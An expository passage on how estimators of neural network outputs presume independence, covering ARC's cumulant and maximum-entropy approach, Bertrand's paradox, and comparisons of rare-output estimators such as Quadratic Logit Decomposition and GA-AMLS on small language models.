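With parity, one high-order relation can matter even when all the lower-order ones vanish. Let X₁ to X₂₀ be independent random signs and let P be their product. Any 20 of these 21 variables are independent, so every cumulant of 20 or fewer different variables is zero, and an estimator that stops at order 20 detects no relation among them. The cumulant of all 21 is 1. A network that had learned to compute P and compare it with the product of the inputs would depend entirely on that cumulant. Raising K to 21 to include it isn't feasible, because even at order 10,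 a layer of 256 neurons has about 4 × 10¹⁷ different cumulants.

ARC suspects that the answer is to give the estimator advice about which higher-order cumulants to track, and to update the advice with each step of training. The post compares the programme to a proof by induction. Random networks are the base case, since all networks start out random, and the rule for updating the advice would be the inductive step, which ARC expects to be much harder. The advice might take the form of a more structured distribution from which the trained weights look like a random draw.

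A comment on *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, an essay about the programme's difficulties, describes the same division of labour. According to the comment, the estimate for a randomly chosen quantity should be accurate even if the argument is empty, but for a highly structured quantity the argument has to explain the structure.

ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) considers a Boolean circuit that returns 1 on 49% of inputs, although mean propagation gives an estimate of 50%. The gap is too large to be chance. One possible cause is that different gates reuse the same inputs and so become correlated. About 10,000 random runs would reveal the gap but not its cause, and what ARC calls a mechanistic estimator has to work from the cause. Suppose its argument gives an average of 0, and it then checks a hundred of the 2ⁿ possible inputs and gets 1 every time. It should raise its estimate only to 100/2ⁿ,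 because nothing in the argument connects those inputs to the rest. To raise the estimate further, it needs an argument that accounts for the correlations.

Wu and colleagues ran one experiment in which the weights did not stay random. They trained a width-8 network to imitate a random width-16 network, using covariance propagation to estimate the difference between the two and adjusting the weights to reduce it. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training on samples with a similar amount of computation. They suggest that the estimates may have become less reliable as the weights moved away from their random starting values. Such an estimate also repeats the same bias at every step, whereas the errors of random samples tend to cancel. The public contest that ARC has since launched to improve on these algorithms also uses random networks.

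## Choosing variables by a general rule: maximum entropy and invariance

Rewiring a circuit can change its gate-by-gate estimate, although it adds no knowledge about the output. One remedy is to set the default by a principle that doesn't refer to gates or neurons. The best-known candidate is maximum entropy, which selects the distribution with the greatest entropy among all those that fit the known facts. Another is invariance, which requires two descriptions of a problem to give the same estimate if nothing we know distinguishes them.

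### Independence as a special case of maximum entropy

The entropy of a variable measures how uncertain its value is, and is defined as H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability of the i-th value. With logarithms to base 2, a fair coin has an entropy of 1, and a coin that always lands heads has an entropy of 0. *Bertrand’s Paradox and the Maximum Entropy Principle* (Shackel and Rowbottom, 2019) traces the maximum entropy rule to the physicist Edwin Jaynes, who in 1957 called the distribution it produces "maximally non-committal with regard to missing information".

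The presumption of independence follows from this rule. The entropy of a pair (X, Y) can't exceed H(X) + H(Y), and it equals that sum only when X and Y are independent. So if we know the distributions of X and Y but nothing about how they are related, the maximum entropy distribution makes them independent. If we know only the means and covariances of several real-valued variables, the maximum entropy distribution is jointly Gaussian. Christiano and colleagues give this as the simplest reason for the Gaussian assumption in covariance propagation.

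But someone still has to list the known facts. Take the three-input circuit with the true value 16/64. If we list only that each of its two AND gates returns 1 with probability 3/8, maximum entropy makes the gates independent and gives 30/64. If we instead list that z₁ XOR z₃ and NOT z₂ each have probability 1/2, it gives 16/64. We could remove the disagreement by also listing the definition of every gate and the distribution of the inputs. Only one distribution would then fit, and its average would be the true answer, but finding that average is the problem we started with. With a shorter list, the estimate depends on which facts we include, and choosing them amounts to choosing the variables.

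### Filling in a missing covariance

The case for maximum entropy is clearest when an estimator knows some covariances and not others. In an example from Christiano and colleagues, X, Y and Z each have mean 0 and variance 1. The covariance of X and Y is 0.9, as is that of Y and Z, but the covariance of X and Z is unknown. Suppose we want the average of (X − 2Y + Z)². Multiplying out the square gives

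1 + 4 + 1 − 4(0.9) − 4(0.9) + 2Cov(X,Z) = −1.2 + 2Cov(X,Z)

With zero for the unknown covariance, cumulant propagation estimates the average of a square as −1.2, which is impossible.

Cov(X,Z) can't be 0 given the other covariances. If c is Cov(X,Z), the determinant of the covariance matrix is (c − 0.62)(1 − c). This determinant can't be negative, so c must lie between 0.62 and 1. The entropy of a Gaussian is a constant plus half the logarithm of the determinant, so entropy is highest where the determinant is largest, at the midpoint, c = 0.81. The estimate is then −1.2 + 1.62 = 0.42.

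The general formula for this case is Cov(X,Z) = Cov(X,Y)Cov(Y,Z)/Var(Y). We can write X = 0.9Y + e and Z = 0.9Y + f, where e and f are the parts of X and Z that are uncorrelated with Y. Each has variance 1 − 0.81 = 0.19. Maximum entropy makes e and f independent of each other, and the formula presumes this independence. Since X − 2Y + Z = −0.2Y + e + f, its variance is 0.04 + 0.19 + 0.19, which is again 0.42.

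So both defaults presume independence, but of different things. Setting the covariance to zero presumes that X and Z are unrelated outright. Setting it to 0.81 presumes that they are unrelated once we know Y. This second kind of independence shows up as a zero in the inverse of the covariance matrix:

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 5.26 | −4.74 | 0 |
| Y | −4.74 | 9.53 | −4.74 |
| Z | 0 | −4.74 | 5.26 |

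Arthur Dempster proved the general result in 1972, in work on covariance selection. As d'Aspremont (2011) summarises it, among all Gaussians that match the known covariances, the one with the greatest entropy has a zero in the inverse covariance matrix wherever a covariance is unknown. This is because maximising a Gaussian's entropy means maximising the log-determinant of its covariance matrix. The derivative of the log-determinant with respect to a missing entry is proportional to the matching entry of the inverse, and at the maximum that derivative is zero. d'Aspremont illustrates the zeros with a variable and two noisy copies of it. The copies have covariance 1 with each other, but the matching entry of the inverse is 0 because they are related only through the original. Speed and Kiiveri (1986), in *Gaussian Markov Distributions over Finite Graphs*, work out which conditional independencies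 follow from a given pattern of zeros, and give two iterative algorithms for finding a matrix that has the known covariances and those zeros in its inverse.

The advantage of maximum entropy over setting unknown covariances to zero grows with the number of variables. Christiano and colleagues take five variables y₁ to y₅ with variance 1, where neighbouring pairs have covariance 0.9 and the other covariances are unknown. Setting the unknown covariances to zero gives an estimate of 5 − 7.2 = −2.2 for the variance of y₁ − y₂ + y₃ − y₄ + y₅. Maximum entropy gives variables k places apart a covariance of 0.9ᵏ, and the estimate is about +1.06. For a chain of a hundred such variables, the estimated variance of the alternating sum is −78.2 with zeros and about 5.8 with maximum entropy.

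Maximum entropy can still give the wrong covariance when assuming zero would be correct. Let X, Z and N be independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and let a computation form Y = (X + Z + √2·N)/2. Y also has variance 1, and its covariance with each of X and Z is 0.5. Someone who knows only these numbers and applies maximum entropy sets Cov(X,Z) to 0.25 and estimates the average of (X + Z)² as 2.5. The true covariance is 0 and the true average is 2. Anyone who can see that the computation made Y from X and Z, rather than the reverse, has a good reason to prefer zero. A list of covariances doesn't record that direction, so a rule that uses only the covariances can't take it into account.

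### The cost of avoiding negative squares

Christiano and colleagues reject replacing negative estimates of squares with 0, because doing so assumes that the terms nobody has calculated exactly cancel the known ones, and so discards whatever the known ones imply. It also breaks the requirement that estimates add up, since the separate estimates of X², XY and the other terms would still sum to −1.2. They also don't want to ignore the covariances that lead to the negative estimates. If A, B, C and D have mean 0, with Cov(A,B) = Cov(C,D) = 1, ignoring the covariances would give an estimate of 0 for the average of ABCD, the product of the four means. But the two covariances seem like a strong reason to expect something closer to 1.

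The same difficulty arises for the permanent of a matrix, which is computed like the determinant except that every term is added. Take three variables with variance 1 and every covariance equal to −1/2. The permanent of their covariance matrix has six terms: one equal to 1, three equal to 1/4, and two equal to −1/8, which sum to 1.5. An estimator given only the last two terms returns −1/4, even though the permanent of a covariance matrix can't be negative. Christiano and colleagues know how to use maximum entropy to improve such estimates when the terms have a particular algebraic structure, but not in general.

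For covariances, we can avoid the problem by tracking all of them or by calculating the maximum entropy distribution. For a chain like the one above, where each variable connects only to its neighbours, the calculation takes time proportional to the number of variables. Other patterns of known entries are harder. In May 2023, ARC's *Prizes for matrix completion problems* offered $5,000 for answering either of two questions about an n × n matrix with m known entries. The first was whether an algorithm can tell, in roughly nm steps, if any valid covariance matrix agrees with those entries. The second was how to find such a matrix equally fast when the entries come from a product AAᵀ, which guarantees that one exists. Any valid matrix would do, so neither question requires finding the maximum entropy matrix.

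According to ARC's *Matrix completion prize results*, nobody fully solved either problem during the contest, and ARC awarded three partial prizes of $500. Angell (2024) later recast both problems as semidefinite programs, a standard form of optimisation over matrices of this kind, in *Polynomial Precision Dependence Solutions to Alignment Research Center Matrix Completion Problems*. Angell's algorithms solve both to within a precision ε, but their running time grows at least in proportion to 1/ε, and ARC had wanted it to grow only with powers of the logarithm of 1/ε. For a precision of one in a million, 1/ε is a million and its logarithm to base 2 is about 20.

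Eric Neyman, a co-author of the 2022 paper, proved a broader limit in the thesis *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024). No efficient estimator of how often a Boolean circuit returns 1 can add up correctly, respect proofs and always keep its estimates between 0 and 1, unless P = PP. P is the class of problems with efficient algorithms, and PP includes the problem of deciding whether a circuit returns 1 on more than half of its inputs. P = PP would imply P = NP, so few theorists expect it. An estimator that fitted one genuine distribution to every proved fact and took all its estimates from that distribution would have all three properties. The theorem therefore appears to rule out an efficient estimator of this sort for circuits in general, whether it chooses the distribution by maximum entropy or in some other way. The thesis describes an algorithm with the first two properties, but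 irrelevant information can change its estimates.

In response, ARC now requires only that the estimate for a particular combination of variables be non-negative after the estimator receives a proof about that combination. The filled-in covariance matrix no longer has to be valid for every combination at once. With X, Y and Z, the estimator could leave the missing covariance at 0 until somebody asks about X − 2Y + Z and points out that a square can't be negative. It would then have to raise the covariance to at least 0.6. At exactly 0.6, the variance of X − 1.8Y + Z would still come out as −0.04, so the estimator would have to change its matrix again if anyone asked about that combination. This approach takes less computation than maximum entropy, but the default now depends on which combinations people have asked about.

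### When no maximum exists

For higher cumulants, there may be no maximum entropy distribution to compute. Christiano and colleagues consider one variable X with mean 0, variance 1, third and fifth cumulants 0, and fourth cumulant 100. The estimator doesn't track the sixth cumulant and sets it to 0. The fourth moment is then 3 + 100 = 103 and the sixth is 15 + 1,500 = 1,515, so the estimated average of (100X − X³)² is

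10,000 − 200(103) + 1,515 = −9,085

Christiano and colleagues give −8,485 because they use 100 for the fourth moment. With either figure, the assumption of zero is badly wrong. The sixth moment of any variable with variance 1 is at least the square of its fourth moment, which is 10,609 here, so the true sixth cumulant is at least 9,094.

Maximizing entropy does not provide a replacement. If we replace one draw in a million from a standard Gaussian with a value close to +100 or −100, the variance rises by only 0.01, but the fourth moment rises by 100 and the sixth by a million. If the outliers are instead near ±1,000 and occur once in ten billion draws, the fourth moment again rises by 100, while the variance barely changes and the sixth moment rises by a hundred million. As we continue to make the outliers rarer and larger in this way, shrinking the Gaussian part slightly to keep the variance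 at 1, the sixth moment grows without limit and the entropy gets as close as we like to that of a Gaussian. The entropy never reaches that value, because the Gaussian is the only distribution with variance 1 that has that much entropy, and its fourth cumulant is 0.

No maximum-entropy density exists when the fourth moment is above the Gaussian value of 3 and nothing is known about higher moments. A density that maximises entropy for a given second and fourth moment must have the form exp(−a − bx² − cx⁴). If c is negative, the total probability is infinite, and if c is zero or positive, the fourth moment can't exceed 3. The Laplace distribution in the rotation example has a fourth moment of 6, so it is one of these cases. The rule therefore gives no answer for heavy-tailed variables, for which the rotation caused the largest errors.

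In other cases a maximum exists but may be hard to compute. Suppose we know the joint distribution of every set of five variables from X₁ to X₆, but not the cumulant that involves all six. Maximum entropy then determines the average of their product, but Christiano and colleagues know of no way to approximate that average in polynomial time.

### Linear and nonlinear changes of variable

Where maximum entropy gives an answer, it passes the test that the gate-by-gate method failed, at least for rotations. For a continuous variable with density p, entropy is −∫ p(x) log p(x) dx. Replacing a vector X with AX, for an invertible matrix A, rescales the density by the same factor everywhere and changes the entropy by log|det A|. This change is the same for every distribution, so the distribution with the greatest entropy stays the same. An estimator given all the means and covariances therefore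 has the same default whether it uses neurons or rotated coordinates.

Nonlinear changes are different. If Y = g(X), where g is smooth and increasing, the density stretches by different amounts in different places, and the entropy of Y is the entropy of X plus the average of log g′(X). This average depends on the distribution, so the ranking can change. Suppose we know only that X lies between 0 and 1. We can describe it by X or by X², and the maximum entropy distribution is uniform in whichever quantity we use:

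| Distribution | Entropy measured in X | Entropy measured in X² | Probability that X is below 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X uniform | 0 | −0.31 | 1/2 |
| X² uniform | −0.19 | 0 | 1/4 |

(The entropies use natural logarithms. Unlike the entropy of a coin flip, continuous entropy can be negative.)

Neural networks apply a nonlinear function at every layer, so the choice of variables matters when we apply maximum entropy to them. Applying it to the inputs of a smooth activation function may give a different default from applying it to the outputs. Measuring entropy relative to a fixed reference distribution removes this dependence on coordinates, but somebody has to choose the reference.

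### Bertrand's paradox and Jaynes's reply

Philosophers of probability have argued about this problem since the 1880s, when the mathematician Joseph Bertrand posed a puzzle about a circle. Draw a chord at random. What is the probability that it is longer than a side of the equilateral triangle that fits inside the circle? In a circle of radius 1, a chord is longer than the side exactly when its midpoint is less than 1/2 from the centre. The answer depends on what "at random" makes uniform:

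| Quantity with a uniform distribution | Probability of a longer chord |
|---|---|
| Distance of the midpoint from the centre | 1/2 |
| Positions of the two ends around the circle | 1/3 |
| Position of the midpoint within the circle's area | 1/4 |

*Liouville Supplemental*, a 2022 blog post, restates the paradox as the fact that a distribution can be uniform in one coordinate system and not in another.

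Jaynes (1973), in *The Well-Posed Problem*, replied that the question has a single answer, determined by what it leaves unspecified. Bertrand didn't give the size or position of the circle, so Jaynes argued that if the problem has a definite solution, it must stay the same when the circle shrinks or shifts slightly. Jaynes imagined straws falling on a floor. A straw that crosses a small circle also crosses a larger one around it, so the same distribution of straws has to meet this requirement for both circles. The density of chord midpoints at distance r from the centre must then be proportional to r^(q−2) for some positive q, and the probability that a chord is longer than the side of the inscribed triangle is (1/2)^q. The answers 1/2 and 1/4 correspond to q = 1 and q = 2, but no value of q gives the distribution with uniform ends, which rules out its answer of 1/3. Requiring the solution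 to stay the same when the circle shifts sideways leaves only q = 1, so the answer is 1/2.

Jaynes called this the method of transformation groups, and described it as indifference between problems instead of between events. He also used it to predict the distribution of chord lengths when straws are tossed at a circle. Any other distribution would require the straws to fall differently on neighbouring circles, which would take more skill than a person tossing them has. Jaynes and a colleague, Charles Tyler, threw broom straws at a five-inch circle on the floor, and the chord lengths from 128 successful tosses closely fitted the prediction.

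Drory (2015) disputes that the symmetries single out one answer. How they translate into equations depends on the process we imagine generating the chords, and Drory argues that each of Bertrand's three answers satisfies them for some process. For instance, someone could pick a random point on the floor and draw the chord with its midpoint there. Points spread evenly over the floor also look the same wherever the circle lies and whatever its size, but the probability is now 1/4. The straw experiment supports 1/2 for tossed straws, but it doesn't show that "at random" had to mean tossing straws.

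Maximum entropy doesn't settle the choice of variables either. Shackel and Rowbottom point out that Jaynes's 1973 paper never calculates an entropy, and they argue that calculating one would not have helped. The set of chords has no natural measure of size, so we must first describe chords by numbers, and some descriptions lead to distributions with unlimited entropy. If all of those distributions gave the same probability of a longer chord, symmetry would require it to be 1/2, since nothing about the set favours longer chords over the rest. But the same reasoning gives probability 1/2 both to chords shorter than half the side and to chords between half the side and the whole side. These two groups make up all the chords that aren't longer, so their total probability would be 1 when it should be 1/2. If we exclude unlimited entropies, the uniform distributions over angle and over distance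 tie for the maximum but still give different probabilities of a longer chord.

The argument about unlimited entropies allows any labelling of the chords, however jumbled, so a defender of maximum entropy could respond by refusing to consider jumbled labellings. But that would leave the tie between angle and distance, which doesn't depend on them. Chechile, in *Bertrand’s Paradox Resolution and Its Implications for the Bing–Fisher Problem*, claims a solution by maximum entropy, but it starts by choosing a variable, the "primary variate", whose entropy we should maximise.

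Jaynes acknowledged that invariance requirements can also be too strict to satisfy. Suppose a mixture of wine and water is at least half wine, and we want the probability that it is at least three-quarters wine. The probability is 1/2 if the fraction of wine is uniform between 1/2 and 1, but 1/3 if the ratio of water to wine is uniform between 0 and 1. Jaynes suggested that this problem leaves so much unspecified that no distribution can satisfy every invariance at once.

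A particular trained network poses the opposite problem, because very little about it is unspecified. We know every weight, and the activation functions act on neurons, not on rotated coordinates, so a rotation generally changes the problem. Renumbering neurons is still a symmetry, because swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves the network's function unchanged. A default estimate shouldn't depend on the numbering, but mean propagation over neurons already meets that requirement, so the requirement does little to narrow the choice of variables.

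### Independence in every rotated basis

Someone might still argue that any preference for a basis needs a reason, and so want a default that treats all rotations alike. The strictest version would presume that the coordinates are independent in every rotated basis, which is true of very few distributions.

Let X and Y be independent, and rotate them by an angle θ to get u = X cos θ + Y sin θ and v = −X sin θ + Y cos θ. If u and v are independent too, every cumulant that mixes them is zero. Take the cumulant of order r that contains u r − 1 times and v once. Cumulants that mix X and Y vanish, which leaves

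−(cos θ)^(r−1) sin θ · κ_r(X) + (sin θ)^(r−1) cos θ · κ_r(Y) = 0

where κ_r(X) is the r-th cumulant of X. For r = 2 this says that X and Y have the same variance. For r = 3 or more, dividing by sin θ cos θ gives (cos θ)^(r−2) κ_r(X) = (sin θ)^(r−2) κ_r(Y). The ratio of cosine to sine changes with the angle, so this can hold for every θ only if both cumulants are zero. All cumulants above the second therefore vanish, and X and Y are Gaussians with equal variance. (Bernstein's theorem reaches the Gaussian part from a single 45-degree rotation, without assuming that the cumulants exist.)

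Maxwell's theorem leads to the same distribution, which Maxwell used for the velocities of gas molecules. Jaynes cites Maxwell's theory as a triumph of reasoning from equally possible cases. Maxwell predicted how the viscosity of a gas depends on its density without data on the positions or speeds of individual molecules. The prediction seemed to contradict common sense, but experiments confirmed it.

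Unlike a gas at rest, a layer of neurons usually has a preferred direction. If a neuron receives a standard normal input and applies a ReLU, its output is zero half the time and never negative, with mean 0.40 and variance 0.34. A Gaussian with that mean and variance is negative about a quarter of the time. Applying a second ReLU leaves the true mean at 0.40, but the Gaussian gives 0.48. Requiring independence in every basis would also force all neurons in the layer to have the same variance. Whitening, a linear change of coordinates that makes every variance one and every covariance zero, can equalize the variances, but it can't remove the higher cumulants.

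A weaker requirement is that the estimate be the same in every basis, without requiring the coordinates to be independent in every basis. Cumulant propagation meets this requirement for the steps between activation functions if it keeps or drops all cumulants of a given order together. It can then preserve non-Gaussian structure, but storing that structure takes a lot of memory. A layer of 256 neurons has about 2.8 million distinct third-order cumulants. If the layer has a basis in which the coordinates are independent, at most 256 of these are nonzero in that basis, but nearly all of them can be nonzero after a typical rotation. An estimator with limited memory would do much better if it found and used that basis, but a rule that treats every basis alike does not allow this.

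## Fitting the variables to measured activations

If a layer's activations are independent in some rotated basis, one way to find that basis is to run the network on a sample of inputs, record the activations, and choose coordinates that fit them. The case for this is strongest in trained networks. Although the architecture fixes which neurons exist, training determines which combinations of them carry information, and we can find those combinations from the recorded activations.

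A sample of recordings will usually contain no example of a rare output, but it may contain many examples of the separate conditions that produce the output when they coincide. An estimator can measure how often each condition occurs and multiply these frequencies, presuming that the conditions are independent.

### Modelling activations layer by layer

The general method comes from the Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024). ARC wanted to estimate how often an AI system would do something catastrophic, even if nobody can find an input that makes it do so. In ARC's hypothetical setup, a second network checks each output and returns 1 for a catastrophe and 0 otherwise. The combined network is a chain of functions f₀, f₁, ..., one for each layer, and the task is to estimate how often the last function returns 1.

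For each layer, we pick a family of distributions simple enough to compute with. We start from a distribution over inputs, apply f₀, and replace the result with the best-fitting member of the next layer's family. We repeat this up to the last layer, and the estimate is the probability that the final distribution assigns to 1. If the families are Gaussian, this is the covariance propagation described earlier.

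Presuming independence lets such a model estimate probabilities far too small to estimate by sampling. In ARC's example, the checker flags an action only if it is too large in 20 directions at once. If the network has a separate feature for each direction, and each feature is active on 1% of inputs, the estimated probability of a flag is (1/100)²⁰ = 10⁻⁴⁰.

ARC considers the framework fundamentally flawed, and better coordinates within a layer would not fix either of the problems it describes. One problem is that the model does not retain how the network computed each value. Suppose the first layer takes x and outputs both x and h(x), where h is so scrambled that its value looks like a coin flip. The second layer computes h(x) again and returns 1 if the two values agree. They always agree, but a simple model of the first layer can't represent the link between x and h(x), so it treats the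 two values as independent and gives an estimate of 1/2. To get the right answer, the estimator would have to detect that both layers compute h(x) and use that value as a single variable in a model of the whole network.

The other problem is whether the modelled activations could occur. If the model allows combinations that no input produces, it will wrongly predict that a network's checks on its own consistency sometimes fail, but a model limited to possible combinations can't express reasonable uncertainty. ARC considers a function that is equally likely to be 0 everywhere or to be 1 at just one of N inputs, when finding out which case holds would take too much computation. A sensible estimate of how often the function returns 1 is 1/(2N). But a model restricted to real inputs can give a positive estimate only by including an input where the function is 1, and there may be none. ARC therefore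 suggests estimating from quantities such as moments, which needn't belong to any actual distribution.

### Quadratic Logit Decomposition

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) model only the last activations of a network, which they measure directly. (This is Gabriel Wu, not the Wilson Wu who worked on wide random networks.) A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, for coming next. In their setting, the model always outputs the token with the highest logit. They want to estimate the probability, over random inputs, that the model outputs a particular target token t.

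The logits are a fixed linear function of the last activation vector v, so the distribution of v determines the answer. Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) estimates it in five steps:

1. Run the model on n random inputs and record the n activation vectors.
2. Whiten them. If μ is their mean and Σ their covariance matrix, find a matrix A with AAᵀ = Σ and replace each v with u = A⁻¹(v − μ). The new coordinates have mean 0 and variance 1 and are uncorrelated.
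3. Choose a direction d, and split each u into a part a along d and a remainder b at right angles to it.
4. Add every a to every b, which gives n² vectors.
5. Return the fraction of these vectors for which t has the highest logit.

Only n of the n² vectors come from real inputs. The others combine part of one activation vector with part of another, which is valid if a and b are independent. This is the only independence QLD assumes. It keeps each b whole, so the remaining coordinates can depend on each other in any way. The Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, a summary of the paper, describes the fitted distribution as "the sum of two independent random variables".

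An example with two dimensions and four samples shows how recombination can help and how it can go wrong. Let the samples (a, b) be (√2, 0), (0, √2), (−√2, 0) and (0, −√2), and let the model output t when a + b exceeds 2.5. Of the 16 recombined pairs, only (√2, √2) meets this condition, so QLD returns 1/16. If a and b are independent, QLD has detected a possible event that none of the four samples contained. But these samples are also the values that a pair of random signs takes after a 45-degree rotation. In that case a and b are never both nonzero, so the true probability is 0.

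QLD needs little computation, even though the 65,536 samples Wu and Hilton used give about 4.3 billion pairs. For any fixed b, the values of a that produce t form a single interval, so a program can sort the a's once and then look up how many fall inside the interval for each b.

### Choosing the direction

After whitening, a and b are uncorrelated for every direction d, so whitening doesn't determine d. Wu and Hilton want a and b to be independent, since otherwise the estimate is biased. They also want a and b to contribute about equally to the output. If t depended only on a, recombination would add nothing, because every a it uses is already in the sample.

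They work out the benefit for two standard normal variables and an output that occurs when a weighted sum of them is large. If p is the probability of that output, the number of samples needed to detect it is roughly:

| The output depends on | Samples needed | For p = 10⁻⁹ |
|---|---|---|
| a alone | 1/p | 1,000,000,000 |
| a + 2b | 1/p^(5/9) | 100,000 |
| a + b | 1/p^(1/2) | 32,000 |

In the models they tested, b has 511 dimensions and a has one, so for most choices of d, b would have nearly all the influence. They therefore point d at the shortest vector in whitened space that makes the model output t. If the whitened activations were Gaussian, this would be the most likely vector that produces t. The set of vectors that produce t is bounded by one flat surface for each rival token. To find the shortest vector in the set, their program repeatedly moves a vector across a surface it is on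 the wrong side of, and shrinks it slightly whenever it is inside the set.

The data determine the whitening, but the direction d depends on the target token, so estimates for different tokens generally rest on different presumptions of independence. The estimates for all the tokens in the vocabulary therefore needn't sum to 1, even though the model always outputs exactly one token.

### Tests on small language models

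Wu and Hilton tested QLD on three transformer language models, with one, two and four layers. They used eight distributions of random input, including hexadecimal strings, English words, Spanish text and Python code, and drew the tokens in each input independently. For each model and distribution, they ran about 4.3 billion inputs to measure the true probabilities, then chose up to 256 target tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each method could run the model about 65,536 times, too few for ordinary sampling to detect most of these tokens even once.

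They compared QLD with a simpler method, Gaussian Logit Difference, which fits a Gaussian to the gap between the target's logit and the highest logit, using the gap's measured mean and standard deviation. They also tested two forms of importance sampling, which searches for inputs that make the target token more likely and then corrects for the bias this introduces. One form chooses each input token separately, and the other takes a random walk through whole inputs. Naive sampling would nearly always return zero, so they used the best constant guess in its place.

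For a true probability p and an estimate q, the loss was p/q − ln(p/q) − 1. An estimate ten times too low costs 6.7 and one ten times too high costs 1.4. The average losses were:

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Gaussian Logit Difference | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, separate tokens | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
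| Importance sampling, random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

QLD beat the Gaussian method on average, but in the four-layer model it did worse on three of the eight input distributions. QLD had the lowest loss of any method in only one of the 24 combinations of model and distribution, Spanish text in the one-layer model.

Wu and Hilton also gave QLD many more samples than the budget allowed. Its estimates improved and then levelled off, still worse than those from importance sampling. They conclude that a poor independence assumption limits QLD. An unequal split between a and b can't explain the remaining gap, because enough samples would make up for the imbalance.

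Wu and Hilton remain interested in methods that fit a distribution to activations because these methods, unlike importance sampling, don't have to find an input that produces the output. For a model that computes a cryptographic hash, nobody can find an input with a given hash, but treating hashes as random gives a good estimate of that hash's probability. In a 2025 talk on the paper, Wu and Hilton call these methods "non-constructive" for this reason.

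### The 2026 re-evaluation

Parulekar and Liu (July 2026) repeated the comparison in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, using the same models and input distributions, and reached a different ranking. They objected to how Wu and Hilton had handled estimates of zero, for which the loss is infinite. Before scoring a method, Wu and Hilton had passed its estimates through a formula fitted to the true probabilities of other tokens, which turned each zero into a small positive number. That adjustment can't be made in practice because the true probabilities are unknown.

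Their replacement loss, for a true probability q and an estimate p, is

q^(α−2) ∫ (t − q)(t + ε)^(−α) dt, integrated from q to p

The small number ε keeps the loss finite when p is zero. The exponent α sets how heavily the loss penalizes underestimates relative to overestimates. At α = 1.5, an estimate ten times too low is penalized about as much as one ten times too high, and at α = 2 the loss is nearly the same as Wu and Hilton's. Parulekar and Liu also corrected a bug in QLD's search for the shortest vector, which had rejected some valid vectors near the boundary. Wu and Hilton had noticed minor bugs in the search and expected them to make no difference, but Parulekar and Liu report that the correction improved QLD.

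They added a method of their own, GA-AMLS, which reaches a rare event in stages. It starts with 2,000 whitened activation vectors and keeps the 40% that come closest to producing t. It copies these to restore the number, moves each copy at random within the region reached so far, and repeats. The estimate is the product of the fractions kept, so a probability of 10⁻⁹ takes about 23 stages. The average losses at α = 1.5 were:

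| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling, separate tokens | 225 | 443 | 707 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 456 | 453 | 380 |
| QLD | 67 | 54 | 47 |
| GA-AMLS | 17 | 51 | 28 |

QLD now beats both forms of importance sampling by a wide margin, largely because they often return zero for the rarest tokens. The margin depends on ε, which sets the penalty for returning zero.

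At α = 2, QLD also beats GA-AMLS in all three models, with a loss of 8 against 670 in the one-layer model. Parulekar and Liu found that QLD systematically overestimates, most of all for the rarest tokens. The loss penalises underestimates severely, which favours a method that overestimates, so QLD's lower loss isn't evidence that its independence assumption is accurate.

The comparison between QLD and GA-AMLS is also less certain than it looks from the averages. A token with probability 10⁻⁹ should appear only about four times in 4.3 billion runs, so its "true" probability has a standard error of about 48%. When Parulekar and Liu left out the tokens with the fewest appearances, GA-AMLS no longer beat QLD in every model at α = 1.5. GA-AMLS also takes 300 to 400 times as long to run as QLD.

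GA-AMLS also assumes independence, as Parulekar and Liu acknowledge. Its random moves follow a fitted distribution in which the 512 whitened coordinates are independent and each has a Student-t distribution, a bell curve with heavier tails than a Gaussian. This brings back the problem of rotation. If A is a valid whitening matrix, so is AQ for any rotation Q, and because the fitted coordinates aren't Gaussian, the distribution depends on which of these matrices the program happens to compute. QLD avoids this problem because its direction d rotates along with the coordinates.

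Parulekar and Liu tried a Student-t distribution that looks the same in every rotated basis. Its coordinates are uncorrelated but tend to be extreme together. They tested it on 12 tokens for each of three input distributions in the two-layer model. For hexadecimal strings, the share of estimates at least a thousand times too low fell from 8% to 0%. That is a difference of one token, so it is only weak evidence that the shared tail helps. The weight of the tails had a much clearer effect, since the share was 92% with independent Gaussian coordinates.

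### Uncorrelated variables that depend on each other

Parulekar and Liu's main criticism of QLD is that whitening makes a and b uncorrelated, which is weaker than making them independent. For example, let X be a standard normal variable, and let a = X and b = X² − 1. Both have mean 0, and their covariance is the average of X³ − X, which is also 0, so a and b are uncorrelated even though a completely determines b.

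Suppose an output requires a > 2 and b > 3. The second condition holds when X is above 2 or below −2, so it always holds when the first does. The true probability of the output is therefore the probability that X exceeds 2, or 0.0228. Presuming independence gives 0.0228 × 0.0455, or about 0.0010, which is 22 times too low. An estimate made by recombining samples of a and b would approach this same wrong answer as the sample grew. Dividing b by √2 to give it variance 1, as whitening would, does not change the true probability or the estimate.

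The same two variables can also produce an overestimate. An output that requires a > 2 and b < 0 never occurs, because b is negative only when X is between −1 and 1. Presuming independence gives an estimate of 0.0228 × 0.683, or about 0.016. So we can't tell from dependence alone whether the estimate will be too high or too low. QLD's overestimates in language models mean that recombined vectors produce the rare tokens more often than real activations do.

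Chapman and Farvardin (2024), in *Interpretable Estimation of CNN Deep Feature Density*, studied such dependence in three trained image-recognition networks, using four sets of images. They replaced each neuron's activation with its rank among all of that neuron's values, so that only the relation between neurons remained. If two neurons are independent, a plot of their ranks is equally dense everywhere. In the deeper layers, the plots were roughly even in the middle but very dense in the corner where both neurons had their largest values. Chapman and Farvardin conclude that many features look independent at typical values but depend strongly on each other at extreme ones.

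They base this on plots of selected pairs. Part of the evenness comes from their method, because they rank the zeros that the ReLUs produce in random order. In one of the networks, about half of the values in the deeper layers were zeros. The dense corner can't come from this shuffling, because it contains only the largest values. The study doesn't cover language models and examines neurons rather than whitened directions, so it doesn't conflict with QLD's overestimates.

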